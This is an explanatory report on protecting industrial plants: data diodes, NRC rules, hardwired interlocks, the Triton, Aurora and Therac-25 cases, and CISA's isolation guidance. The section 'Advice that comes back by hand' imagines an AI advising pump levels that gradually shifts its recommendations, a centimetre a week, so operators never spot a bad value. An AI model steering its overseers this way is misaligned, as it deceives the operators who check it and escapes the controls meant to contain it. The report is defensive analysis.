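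Current systems automate most of the review. Australian Signals Directorate (2025) lists diodes among their components, along with content filters, software that opens suspicious files in a sealed test environment, identity checks and audit logs. It says cross-domain security involves more than a diode alone.

A typical import begins with a protocol break, in which the system strips off the network packaging a file arrived in and builds new packaging, so malformed headers never reach the plant. Next, software converts the file from a complicated format into a simple one. Formats such as PDF need large programs to read them, and large programs have flaws that a malicious file may exploit. A hardware circuit then checks that the simple version has exactly the permitted structure, and only files that pass reach the plant.

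The circuit checks the data after conversion because a hostile file may well take over the conversion software, which has to read complicated data. Even then, the software can pass its output only to the circuit, which discards anything that does not fit the permitted structure. Tutin, writing for the security vendor Glasswall, calls this "transform and verify" and credits the idea to the NCSC. Glasswall's version runs the check on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the manufacturer can configure for one narrow task. The NCSC treats structural verification in hardware as the minimum for untrusted content.

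A correctly structured file can still be harmful. For example, a well-formed message could set a pump's start level to nine metres when the chamber is only six metres deep. The NCSC therefore advises specifying the permitted values too, and unpacking any data encoded inside other data before checking it. This works for a short list of set points, but a new control program is much harder to check because a circuit cannot determine whether a thousand lines of logic will run the pumps safely.

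These systems also need a good deal of upkeep. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* lists 13 principles from the NCSC's older guidance, which cover patching, management and the people who run the system as well as attacks on the content. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, newer advice largely replaces those principles for new designs. The newer advice describes a pipeline of functions that build confidence in data as it moves, and recommends this approach to organisations that expect targeted attacks with significant consequences. The operator of a large electricity grid would fit that description, but a small waterworks that only needs to publish its flow rates would do better with one outward diode.

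### The US nuclear rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) comes closer to strongly recommending data diodes than to requiring them, though accounts of the nuclear industry often say that US regulators require them. OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode* is more carefully worded and lists the NRC among several bodies whose standards "mandate or strongly recommend" one-way hardware.

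The binding rule, section 73.54 of the federal nuclear regulations, dates from 2009. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026), it requires every power reactor operator to protect the digital systems that serve safety, security and emergency preparedness, and to carry out an NRC-approved cybersecurity plan. In October 2010 the commissioners decided that the rule also covers equipment outside the reactor systems if it affects radiological safety.

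The rule requires "high assurance" that these systems are protected, and Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one way to achieve it. OPSWAT reads the guide as preferring one-way flow for monitoring safety systems. But regulatory guides are not binding. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-5061* (2018), a proposed revision of the same guide, states that operators may use other methods that satisfy the regulation. Once an operator's approved plan includes a diode, though, the operator must install it, because the rule requires operators to follow their plans.

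In 2013 a working group led by ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, ruled out firewalls for connecting the most critical class of industrial networks, such as those that control railway switching, to any less critical ones. It permitted only one-way technology for these connections.

US policy is moving towards giving operators more choice. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing prescriptive security rules with ones that set a required result, in areas including cybersecurity. The NRC's accompanying list of draft guides includes a second revision of Guide 5.71.

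Operators can already choose an alternative regulation, section 73.110, which suits new reactor designs. The NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide to that section, asks for "reasonable assurance" and has operators choose protective measures after analysing which accidents or break-ins a cyberattack could cause. An operator could use that analysis to argue that a particular link does not need a diode. The argument would have to account for forgotten connections that appear in no one's analysis, like the consultant's line at Davis-Besse.

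### Flaws and ways round

By mid-2015 there was no public report of anyone making a data diode carry traffic backwards. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since few industrial plants used diodes at the time and military users rarely publish their failures. The physics is a better reason for confidence, because an attacker cannot add a missing light source over the network.

The servers on either side of a diode are more exposed than the optical link between them. OPSWAT's comparison of firewalls and diodes describes diodes as immune to remote attacks on software, which is fair for the link but too broad for the whole product. One of the company's own diodes has Linux servers on both sides, with a web interface for administrators, a configuration database and other services (OPSWAT, 2024). Its security evaluation covers the modules that send and receive data, but not these other parts.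 A flaw in the office-side server could let an intruder falsify or delete the plant's data, but not reach the plant. On the plant side, malware already present could use a flaw in the sending server to stop the data or send false readings.

Installation mistakes can do more damage than flaws of this kind. If administrators connect the management ports of both servers to the same network, they create a two-way path around the diode. A shared backup system or a supplier's modem elsewhere in the plant can do the same. The owner therefore has to search for other connections as thoroughly as if the plant were air-gapped.

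A plant behind an outward diode still needs updates. Staff carry them in by USB stick or laptop, with the same risks as at any isolated site, or the owner opens a temporary connection for a supplier and forgets to close it. A diode at the boundary also doesn't stop an insider, who can change a controller's program from an engineering workstation or send confidential designs to an accomplice over the outward link.

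### Advice that comes back by hand

Data can also return to a plant as a recommendation that someone types in. Suppose a company outside a pumping station runs an AI that receives the station's water levels and electricity use through an outward diode. Each morning the AI emails an operator pump start levels that should save power, and the operator enters them at the screen. The diode is intact, and the AI cannot directly command the pumps, which follows the NCSC's advice for analytics. But because the operator enters the levels, the AI can recommend one, watch how the water responds and adjust its next recommendation, which completes the feedback loop that the diode was meant to prevent.

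The loop is slower and more restricted than a network connection. A few numbers pass through it each day, and the operator can enter only the settings that the screen offers, so the AI cannot rewrite the controller's program this way. The operator can also refuse a recommendation, but the value of this safeguard depends on whether the operator can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. After a year of sound advice that cut the electricity bill, few people would recalculate the figures every morning, and an AI that raised the start level by a centimetre a week might never suggest a number that looked wrong.

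The owner can further limit the AI's influence by having an engineer work out safe limits without the AI's help and program the controller to reject anything outside them. An operator could also compare each recommendation with a simple calculation done inside the plant. But limits on single values will not catch every harmful combination. For example, if two start levels are both at the top of their allowed ranges when a storm arrives, the pumps will start too late to keep the chamber from overflowing.

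## Local interlocks and controls that no network can reach

An interlock can prevent damage even when a harmful command gets past the barriers around a plant's network. It is a device or circuit that prevents or stops an action unless set physical conditions are met. A hardwired interlock is made of wires, relays or mechanical parts and has no program that an intruder could change.

### What each device senses and does

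In a relief valve, a spring presses a disc over an opening in a vessel or pipe, and the fluid inside pushes the other way. When the fluid pushes harder than the spring, the disc lifts and fluid escapes until the pressure drops and the spring closes the valve again. The opening pressure depends on how tightly the spring is screwed down, so someone has to use a spanner to change it.

A mechanical overspeed trip stops a turbine from spinning itself apart, which can happen when its generator suddenly loses its load. A spring holds a small weight inside the shaft. The outward force on the weight grows with the square of the shaft's speed, so a 10 percent increase in speed raises the force by 21 percent. At a set speed, the weight overcomes the spring, moves outward and strikes a lever. The lever releases a latch, and the steam valve slams shut.

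A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes. Engineers can wire several contacts in series, so that current reaches a pump's motor only if all of them are closed. One contact might open when the motor overheats, another when the pump runs dry and another when someone presses the emergency stop. A cut wire also stops the pump, which is usually the safe result. At a drainage station like Winnipeg's, though, the danger is a pump that stays off. Designers might therefore wire a float switch near the top of the wet well to start a pump whatever the PLC commands.

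A local/remote selector switch can only be turned by hand, but how well it protects a machine depends on its wiring. In one design, turning the switch to Local disconnects the PLC's wire from the motor starter, so no network command can start the motor. In another, the switch only sends its position to the PLC, whose program controls whether remote commands take effect. An intruder who rewrites that program can bypass the switch. The two designs look identical from the front of the cabinet. In one test of AI agents, a local setting blocked a motor start. However, operators who run dozens of sites from one control room have to leave most of these switches in Remote, which doesn't block network commands.

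The key switch on many PLCs blocks reprogramming. The Triconex, a widely used safety controller, accepts program downloads only when its key is in the Program position, as Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems* explains. The switch does not protect against a bad program that an engineer loads in good faith.

### Safety controllers run programs too

A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a separate controller whose only task is to shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. Plants use one when a shutdown depends on too many readings for a relay circuit to handle easily. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an industrial security company's analysis of an attack on a Triconex SIS, describes a safety controller as a PLC built to a higher standard. The Triconex has three processors that run the same logic and vote on every output. If one differs from the other two, the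 controller takes it out of service. Engineers can configure the outputs to go to a safe state if the processors or the power fail.

These precautions work well against random faults, since two processors are unlikely to produce the same error at the same time. They protect much less against an intruder who loads altered logic, because all three processors will run it and produce the same output.

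Many owners also connect the SIS to the same network as the ordinary controllers. According to Dragos, this saves wiring and lets operators see the safety system's readings on their usual screens, but an intruder on that network can then attack both. Some owners separate the two with a firewall that only lets readings out, and keep the safety system's engineering workstation on the protected side. An engineer then has to walk to that workstation to change the program, which Dragos considers tolerable because such changes should be rare. A data diode or a completely separate safety network gives stronger protection.

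An instrumentation textbook reproduced by Technocrazed calls analogue control systems "completely immune" to remote attack, because physical laws and component properties determine their behaviour and there is no code to edit. This is true of the control logic, but an analogue device still responds to the signal it receives. If that signal passes through a computer on its way from the sensor, an intruder may be able to falsify it.

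### What each layer is worth

Safety engineers often estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying the rate of dangerous upsets by the chance that each protective layer fails. For example, a pressure vessel might have a dangerous upset once a decade, an automatic trip in its ordinary control system that fails 1 time in 10, and a relief valve that fails 1 time in 100.

The SIS takes one more step to work out. Suppose that it fails dangerously at a rate of 0.000002 per hour, and that nobody notices such a failure until the yearly test. A year has 8,760 hours, so by the end of it the chance of a hidden failure is about 0.000002 × 8,760 = 0.01752. The chance starts at zero after each test and rises steadily, so the average over the year is half of that, 0.00876. The accident rate is then

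0.1 × 0.1 × 0.00876 × 0.01 = 0.000000876

or about 9 in 10 million a year.

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. An intruder who controls the plant's network can disable both programmable layers and then cause the upset on purpose.

| Situation | Chance that an upset becomes an accident |
|---|---|
| Only random failures | About 9 in 1,000,000 |
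| Intruder disables the control-system trip | About 9 in 100,000 |
| Intruder disables the trip and the SIS | 1 in 100 |
| Intruder disables both, and the vessel has no relief valve | Certain |

If an intruder disabled both layers and caused an upset once a century, the vessel would have an accident from this cause about once in 10,000 years, more than 100 times the rate from random failures. Without the valve, it would have one every century. Testing the SIS twice a year would halve the risk from random failures but would not reduce the risk from an intruder.

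Even the 1 in 100 figure may be too optimistic, because it covers only valves that stick, and a valve can also be too small. Engineers size valves for the upsets they expect. Suppose one pump feeds the vessel 15 tonnes an hour, a second pump is on standby, and the valve can release 20 tonnes an hour. If the outlet is blocked while one pump runs, the valve can release the full flow. If an intruder closes the outlet and starts both pumps, 30 tonnes an hour enter the vessel, and the pressure keeps rising even with the valve wide open. The owner could fit a larger valve, or add a relay circuit that prevents the two pumps from running together. Either way, someone has to work out what the equipment can physically do, including in combinations that no operator would choose.

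### Triton

In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware is usually called Triton, after the Triconex controllers it attacked, though Dragos calls it Trisis and the US government calls it HatMan. OT Security Notes (2026) attributes it to Russia and describes it as the first known malware designed to attack safety systems, though Stuxnet had earlier interfered with its target's protection system.

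The plant had made two mistakes. It had connected the SIS to the operations network, which was against standard practice according to Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident*, and it had left the controller's key in the Program position during normal operation. After taking over a computer that could communicate with the controller, the intruders ran a program disguised as a tool for analysing the controller's logs. The program inserted a hidden component into the controller's running software. According to *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, this component let the intruders read and change the controller's memory whenever they liked.

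Dragos wrote in December 2017 that the key's Run position would have prevented arbitrary changes to the safety logic, but CISA later reported that the intruder's component, once in place, accepts commands in every key position, including Run. The key therefore has to be in Run before the intruder arrives. This suggests that the controller's software enforces the key's setting, as with a selector switch that only reports its position. A full reset removes the component, which exists only in memory.

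Newer Triconex controllers check digital certificates before they accept a program. CISA doubts that this would stop the same intruders, because the certificates are stored on the engineering workstation, and an intruder who has taken it over could use them. A metal key doesn't have that weakness because the engineer carries it.

A press article circulated by InfoSec News reports that a flaw in the intruders' code caused a safety system to halt the plant in June 2017, and that staff blamed a mechanical glitch. When several more systems tripped in August and stopped the plant again, the owners called in investigators, who found the malware. The *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) says the safety instrumented system began a safe shutdown because a check of its code had failed. Safety controllers there were designed to stop the plant if they became faulty, and this worked even on a controller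 that intruders had altered. But this was partly luck, since more carefully written code might have passed the check.

Dragos considers a forced shutdown the most likely result of an attack on a plant's safety instrumented system (SIS), because operators will probably stop or slow the plant if they can't trust the SIS. Destroying equipment is much harder, because the intruder has to find a point in the process where losing the SIS would lead to damage that no physical device would prevent. Dragos doubts that anyone could learn enough about a plant to do this by spying on its network alone.

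CISA takes the threat of physical harm more seriously. It thinks someone had very likely developed a second piece of malware to disrupt the ordinary controls at the same time, which is the scenario in the third row of the table above. It says people could then have been harmed, "barring the presence of additional safety mechanisms". The two analyses agree that the remaining defence is equipment the malware can't alter. Dragos's doubts are reassuring only while detailed knowledge of a plant is hard to get, and attackers may be able to find much of it in document systems shared with the office.

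### The Aurora generator test

In March 2007 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, showed what can happen to a generator without an interlock to stop its circuit breaker from closing at the wrong moment. Before the breaker connects the generator to the grid, their alternating voltages must match in size and frequency, and their peaks must coincide. If the breaker closes when the peaks are out of step, the grid wrenches the generator's heavy rotor towards the right position.

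EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, reports that the laboratory repeatedly opened a generator's breaker and closed it out of step with the grid. The stress eventually damaged the machine, and Department of Homeland Security officials released a video of the test later that year. The generator was a 3.8 MVA diesel unit, according to GE Digital Energy's *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015).

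Plants normally prevent this with a synchronism-check relay, which blocks the breaker from closing unless the two sides match. GE Digital Energy, whose parent company sells such relays, notes that the test circuit didn't include this check because the laboratory assumed an attacker had already defeated it. The test therefore showed that commands to a breaker can wreck a generator, but not that an attacker could get past the relay.

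Whether an intruder could defeat the relay over a network depends on the kind of relay. Many modern relays are small computers with adjustable settings, and an intruder who could change those settings remotely might widen the mismatch that the relay permits. An older electromechanical relay has contacts wired in series with the breaker's closing coil, and an intruder would have to go to the cabinet to bypass them. Other relays monitor the generator after the breaker closes. Like the relief valve, they are set for accidents, and an intruder can deliberately cause something worse. They tolerate brief disturbances to avoid disconnecting the generator needlessly, and a fast enough sequence of switching may do damage within that tolerance.

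Hardwired protection can also fail without an attack. Energy Central's *Catastrophic Generation Event Analysis* describes a test of a new generator breaker at a power plant. When staff put the breaker's local/remote switch in Remote, it closed out of phase. A fault recorder installed only to monitor the output of the synchronism-check relay had a shorted input, which let current bypass the relay and reach the breaker's closing coil.

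### The Therac-25

Two generations of a radiation therapy machine allow an unusually direct comparison between hardwired and programmed interlocks. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the newer machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses because of faults in its design and software, with no network or intruder involved.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the older Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. When the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), designed the Therac-25 around a computer, it chose not to duplicate all of them and left more of the checking to software. People sometimes say, less exactly, that AECL removed the hardware interlocks.

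The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could treat patients with electrons or convert the electrons into X-rays, and each mode needed its own magnet settings and its own equipment in the beam's path. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator entered X-ray mode by mistake and quickly corrected it to electron mode. The magnets took about 8 seconds to set, and the program missed corrections finished within that time, which left the machine with some settings for X-rays and others for electrons. This happened to two patients three weeks apart, and both died. Simulations suggested that the first had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

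A separate error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program skipped a check of the equipment's position whenever a counter read zero. The counter could hold numbers only up to 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed a button at that moment, and a patient due to receive 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

The Therac-20 contained the Tyler error too. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on the centre's Therac-20, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. After the Tyler accidents he investigated and found that certain ways of editing the treatment data triggered the same bug. The protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance. Leveson and Turner conclude that designers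 must make the whole system safe despite errors in its software.

The interlocks had also hidden the error. The fuses had been blowing ever since the centre acquired the machine, but nobody knew the program was at fault until Borger looked into it. Staff at the Saudi plant made a similar mistake when they blamed the June shutdown on a mechanical glitch. A trip with no obvious cause may be the first sign of a software flaw or an intruder, so it is worth investigating even if nothing has broken.

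AECL was slow to restore hardware interlocks. In November 1985 a Canadian regulator asked it for additional ones, and four more overdoses followed. In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration told AECL it needed to add a hardware interlock on the turntable that moved equipment into the beam. AECL added one, along with an independent sensor for the turntable's position and a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

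AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, regards such figures as a general problem. She writes that in 30 years of investigating accidents and reading reports on software-related ones, she has found in every case that a probability calculation had persuaded decision-makers the accident couldn't happen. She prefers the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and had not lost a submarine in 54 years.

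Her objection also applies to the pressure vessel. The figure of 9 in 10 million is unreliable as a forecast because the calculation leaves out design errors and staff mistakes. The comparison between the table's rows is more dependable, because an intruder who disables both programmable layers removes their protection whatever their failure rates were. Leveson also finds that designers of medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons still often replace hardware interlocks with software. Where they keep hardware backups, software often controls them, which removes much of the protection they offer against an intruder.

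### Danzig, Idaho and the law of 2019

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made the case for non-digital parts to policymakers in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014). He makes nine recommendations for coping with insecure computers. One, in Langner's summary, is to give up some of the benefits of digital technology to make key systems more secure. For industrial control, Danzig suggests analogue components as fail-safes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

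In a 2015 interview with Defense One, Danzig said that analogue parts won't keep intruders out of a network and that he wouldn't generally prescribe them for protecting secrets. He values them where someone could corrupt a physical system, such as a power grid or a steel mill.

The control-security specialist Ralph Langner made a similar case in early 2014. Slashdot's *Is Analog the Fix For Cyber Terrorism?* (2014) reports that he acknowledged analogue systems are increasingly difficult to maintain and engineers who can run them are hard to find, and that he suggested government support could help with both. These problems are a strong objection to running a whole plant on analogue controls, but a weaker one to keeping a few backstops. A plant with a digital control room can still have a float switch and a relief valve, which a technician can test without knowing how to tune an analogue controller.

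Idaho National Laboratory developed a method for deciding where such backstops should go, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE). It assumes that a skilled and determined adversary can and will get into the network, as Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering* puts it. Industrial Cyber's *CIE and CCE methodologies can deliver engineered industrial systems* lists four phases, which a city could apply to a pumping station like Winnipeg's:

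1. *Consequence prioritisation.* The staff decide which outcome would be worst, perhaps sewage flooding nearby homes during a storm.
2. *System-of-systems analysis.* They trace everything that the pumps depend on, including the level sensor, the PLC, its program, the power supply and the contractors who have access.
3. *Consequence-based targeting.* They plan the attack as an adversary would. An intruder might falsify the level reading and suppress the alarm so that the pumps stay off.
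4. *Mitigations and protection.* They look for a change that would defeat the plan even if the intruder controlled every computer, such as a float switch wired straight to a pump starter.

The laboratory works with the US Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Defense to apply the method, mainly to organisations whose loss would affect national security. Idaho National Laboratory's *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021) promises "engineering solutions—not just cyber controls", though that wording allows both. Peterson (2021), a control-security commentator, liked much of the method but was disappointed that it isn't primarily about reducing consequences. He pointed out that its promoters had spent more than two years arguing that a nation-state could gain administrator access whatever the owner did. If so, the consistent response is to limit the damage an attacker with that access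 can do, and further network defences in the fourth phase fit poorly with the premise.

There is little evidence that the method works. R&D World's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering*, a product description, calls it "transformationally effective" in pilot studies with a large electric utility and a national security platform, but the text is promotional and gives no measurements. A fair test would be difficult because the attacks the method is meant to defeat are rare. An owner could at least check the fourth phase by disconnecting the PLC, filling the chamber and seeing whether the float switch starts the pump.

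Senators Angus King and Jim Risch introduced a bill to have the government study simpler controls for the electricity grid. The options included "analog and nondigital control systems", purpose-built control systems and physical controls, according to Utility Dive. The Senate version authorised $10 million for a pilot programme and $1.5 million for a working group and reports, according to BillTrack50. Congress passed the measure in December 2019 as part of the annual defence act.

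The law required the Secretary of Energy to run a two-year pilot in the national laboratories with energy companies and equipment makers. *Senate Report 116-71* explains that the companies would take part voluntarily. The pilot was to look for new kinds of vulnerability and evaluate ways to isolate critical control systems. A working group was to turn the results into a national engineering strategy. The Department of Energy's summary of these duties, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)*, gives no findings from the pilot.

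The clearest result is a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, which the department has since released. Control Global's *Cyber-informed engineering protects proactively* reports that the strategy's five pillars guide the laboratory's research, and that the laboratory has worked with Auburn University and the University of Texas at San Antonio to add the subject to engineering courses. This could matter in the long run, because leaving room for a relief valve or a manual switch in a new plant is cheaper than adding one later. But the strategy covers system design in general and doesn't settle the bill's question of whether grid operators could practicably put analogue devices in their most critical systems.

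### What interlocks leave open

Interlocks protect equipment and people, often by stopping the process. An overspeed trip protects a turbine from damage, but it also cuts off the electricity the turbine supplies. An intruder who only wants a blackout can therefore make the interlocks shut the plant down by pushing the process over a limit or feeding false readings to the safety instrumented system (SIS). At a waterworks or a hospital's power supply, the loss of service may itself put lives at risk.

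Damage can also occur within an interlock's limits. An intruder could wear out a pump early by starting and stopping it too often, or spoil a batch of medicine by keeping it slightly too cool, without reaching any pressure or speed that an interlock guards against. An AI that the owner allows to write set points could do the same. A relief valve limits the damage this AI can do to the vessel, but does not affect whether it runs the plant well.

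Maintenance temporarily removes the protection. Technicians may have to isolate a relief valve to test it, or fit a jumper (a short wire that bypasses a contact) to keep a process running while they replace a sensor. If the relief valve in the earlier example is out of service for three days a year while the vessel stays in use, it is unavailable 0.8 percent of the time. This raises the chance that it fails during a random upset from 1 percent to about 1.8 percent. But an intruder who can read the maintenance schedule on the office network can wait for those three days, when the valve cannot protect the vessel at all.

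Owners can reduce this risk by fitting two relief valves with a changeover mechanism that always leaves one in service, or by stopping the process during the work. They also need a reliable way to find forgotten jumpers and keys left in the wrong position. A list in the control system is a poor choice because an intruder could edit it. Numbered tags on the jumpers and a key board in the control room are harder to falsify from outside, but they work only if staff follow the routine. Staff could also leave a key in Program after receiving a fake request that appears to come from the manufacturer.

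## Disconnecting in a crisis and running without outside links

Few owners can keep a plant disconnected all year, but many could disconnect it for some weeks when an attack looks likely, if they had prepared. In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate's CI Fortify programme asked operators of vital infrastructure to be able to run their critical services for three months with no link to any other network, and to completely rebuild the computers behind those services if necessary.

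CISA followed in May 2026, saying it wants operators to be able to run in isolation "for weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reports. It wants them to plan for a conflict in which telecoms, the internet and suppliers are unreliable and intruders already have some access to the plant's network. Assuming that intruders have access is reasonable, since Chinese state-backed intruders have already got into US networks. In July the two agencies and their partners published a detailed guide to isolation. In its announcement, CISA (2026) called physical isolation the "most risk-effective solution".

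### Preparing to disconnect

The guide's method has six steps. The operator first picks out the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service. Next it identifies the customers who can't go without it, such as a military base, and sets a target for them in physical units, such as megawatts or gallons a day. A low target makes isolation easier because fewer systems have to keep working. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said power and transport companies can choose to serve one customer over another, but water systems aren't designed to work that way. A waterworks may therefore have to keep nearly everything running.

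In the third step, staff group devices that are equally critical and exposed. They then map every connection to the vital systems, including cloud services, suppliers' remote access and links to neighbouring utilities. For each link, they record how quickly they would have to restore it and how much recent data they could tolerate losing. Staff can cut a link early if the plant can run without it for a month, but they need a substitute first if its loss would affect the plant within ten minutes.

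Many operators would struggle to map their networks. Honeywell surveyed 603 security and operations leaders in critical infrastructure, and only 21 percent reported having a complete list of what is on their networks, according to Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026). The gaps often involve building equipment such as chillers and lifts. Servers will shut down without the chillers that cool them, so the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wants operators to manage cooling and physical security from their most critical networks.

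In the fifth step, the operator builds isolation points, where staff can cut a link cleanly, and moves shared services into the plant. Isolation points inside the plant also let staff cut off one infected area while keeping the others running.

The last step is to write a plan and test it. The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to keep a paper copy, and to test all the vital systems together because a partial test can miss a dependency. Suppose the control room's logins fall back on a server at a substation, which relies on the office. If engineers isolate only the control room, the test succeeds because staff can still log in through the substation, but nobody could log in if the substation were isolated too.

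### Five stages at a transmission company

The guide illustrates the plan with a fictional company that runs high-voltage power lines. The company cuts its links in five stages, and the last column of the table below gives the likely effect of each.

| Stage | What the company cuts | What its staff have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to the plant's systems for people working remotely | Travel to a company site |
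| 2 | Remote access from the company's own premises | Work at machines inside the plant network |
| 3 | All links between the plant's systems and other company systems | Carry orders and records across by hand |
| 4 | Lower-priority links to other operators' control systems | Exchange some readings by telephone |
| 5 | Every remaining link | Coordinate with the rest of the grid by voice, if the lines still work |

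The first two stages mostly just take extra time, so the company could start them in response to little more than a warning. The third removes the route from the office, which many intruders use. The company keeps its most important links to other grid operators until the end because electricity flows between their networks. If it can't see a neighbour's lines, it may not know that switching off one of its own would overload them. But an intruder in a neighbour's control system could still use those links after the third stage.

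The Directorate wants the company to define the trigger for each stage in advance. It also insists that a gradual plan end in total isolation of the most vital systems, so rehearsing only the first three stages is not enough.

### What stops working, and when

Logins and name lookups that still depend on the office fail within minutes of disconnection. Other failures take days or months to appear. For example, many devices lease their network addresses from a central server. On Windows networks a lease typically lasts eight days, and a device that can't renew it by then loses its address, so a test lasting one afternoon would not reveal the problem.

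Clocks drift more slowly. An ordinary computer clock may gain or lose 2 seconds a day. Engineers who investigate a grid fault compare records from several substations to the millisecond, and a clock drifting at that rate is a millisecond out after 43 seconds. Windows logins by default allow the clocks on two machines to differ by up to 5 minutes. If one clock gains 2 seconds a day and the other loses 2, they reach that limit after 75 days, before the three months that Australia asks for are over.

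Software licences can also expire during isolation. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that CISA has asked suppliers to look for contract and licensing terms, tied to server connections, that could stop an operator from isolating a plant. A program that must contact its maker every 30 days would fail 30 days into a three-month isolation.

The plant also loses remote support from its supplier's engineers. They may be hard to get in person because every operator in the region will want them at once, along with fuel and treatment chemicals. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 58 percent of respondents said they would shut down or be unable to operate within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations,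 SANS Finds* (2026). A three-month isolation is less alarming than a permanent loss, but a controller could break at any point during it.

Disconnection also affects other utilities, because staff at both companies have to relay the messages that their control systems used to exchange. The companies therefore have to agree on the procedure beforehand.

### Colonial Pipeline

In 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut down the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States as a precaution after a ransomware attack, even though the known infection was in the company's office systems. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, the shutdown covered 8,850 kilometres of pipeline and caused fuel shortages on the East Coast for a week. The directorate cites the case as an example of how plants depend on office IT.

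A company in this position can have good reasons to stop pumping. If staff can't tell whether the intruder has reached the plant, continuing may be dangerous. Even if they are sure it hasn't been reached, they may need office records to know whose fuel is in the pipe, where it should go and what to charge for it. A barrier that keeps the intruder away from the pumps solves only the safety problem. To keep delivering, the company also needs a way to schedule and record deliveries without the office, even if that means using paper forms and sending bills weeks late.

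Such shutdowns may be common. In a security vendor's survey of 100 US oil and gas operators, presented in Tosi's *Oil and Gas Operators Are Confident They Can Detect a Cyberattack* (2026), 48 percent said they had shut down plants as a precaution after incidents in office IT. The survey covered only the weeks between 28 February and April 2026, when Iranian-aligned groups were unusually active. Even so, 99 of the 100 operators reported a cyber incident in that period, which suggests that the survey included minor ones.

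### How ready operators are

Managers are more confident than the people who would have to run the plant that it could keep operating during a cyberattack. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that every industrial security chief in the SANS survey expected operations to continue if intruders took over the company's office IT. Thirty-eight percent expected to run indefinitely on isolated plant systems, and the other 62 percent expected to manage for a time on manual controls. SANS also asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours. Only 15 percent said yes, 34 percent said partly and 40 percent didn't know.

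The two groups' results differ partly because they answered different questions. The practitioners had to imagine losing their central control software, whereas a well-prepared plant keeps that software running inside its boundary. The 15 percent figure therefore measures the fallback for when isolation fails. It is still a poor result, since 48 hours is a small fraction of three months. Companies could learn more from their exercises by including plant managers and front-line operators, but only 58 percent of the leaders said that theirs required these staff to take part. Many companies also depend on the knowledge of a few people, as 68 percent of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or put operations at severe risk.

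Few figures on the cost of isolation are public. The Directorate says only that isolation will take time and investment. Much of the cost probably comes from duplicate servers, spare parts and extra staff, which bring in no revenue in a normal year.

CISA offers assessments of whether an operator can run in isolation. Its regional offices, which do much of this work, have lost many people to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations. The administration has approved 329 new hires across the agency, but Alger reports in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (2026) that CISA will also roll back services that support critical infrastructure.

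Results from these assessments are still to come. In September 2026 CISA and its foreign partners were carrying them out and planned to turn the findings into practical advice, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. Matthew Rogers, a control-systems expert at the agency, warned that short, isolated tests can make a plan look sound when it isn't. In October a programme of discussion-based exercises was "getting ready to launch", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*, which gave no date. There is good reason to think that preparation helps, but no published evidence yet shows that a typical utility can last three months.

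The SANS survey offers some indirect support. Among organisations whose recovery plans include the plant's systems and are tested every year, 46 percent expected to restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27 percent of all respondents. Both figures are the organisations' own estimates, and the better-prepared group may also have more money and staff.

### The price of staying isolated

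An isolated plant becomes harder to defend over time. After three months it will have missed about three of Microsoft's monthly updates, which staff should install before they reconnect it. Outside security analysts can no longer see its logs unless the owner keeps an outward data diode running, which the Directorate allows. Staff also carry in more files on USB sticks while the scanning stations fall further behind, so by the tenth week the plant's own maintenance crew may pose a greater risk than a remote intruder.

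The Directorate concedes that full physical isolation may be impractical for operators with widely scattered sites or services that customers reach over the internet. For connections over a carrier's lines, it again recommends a dedicated encryption device as the substitute. The device should accept only traffic from the encrypted tunnel, and staff should manage it only from inside the critical network.

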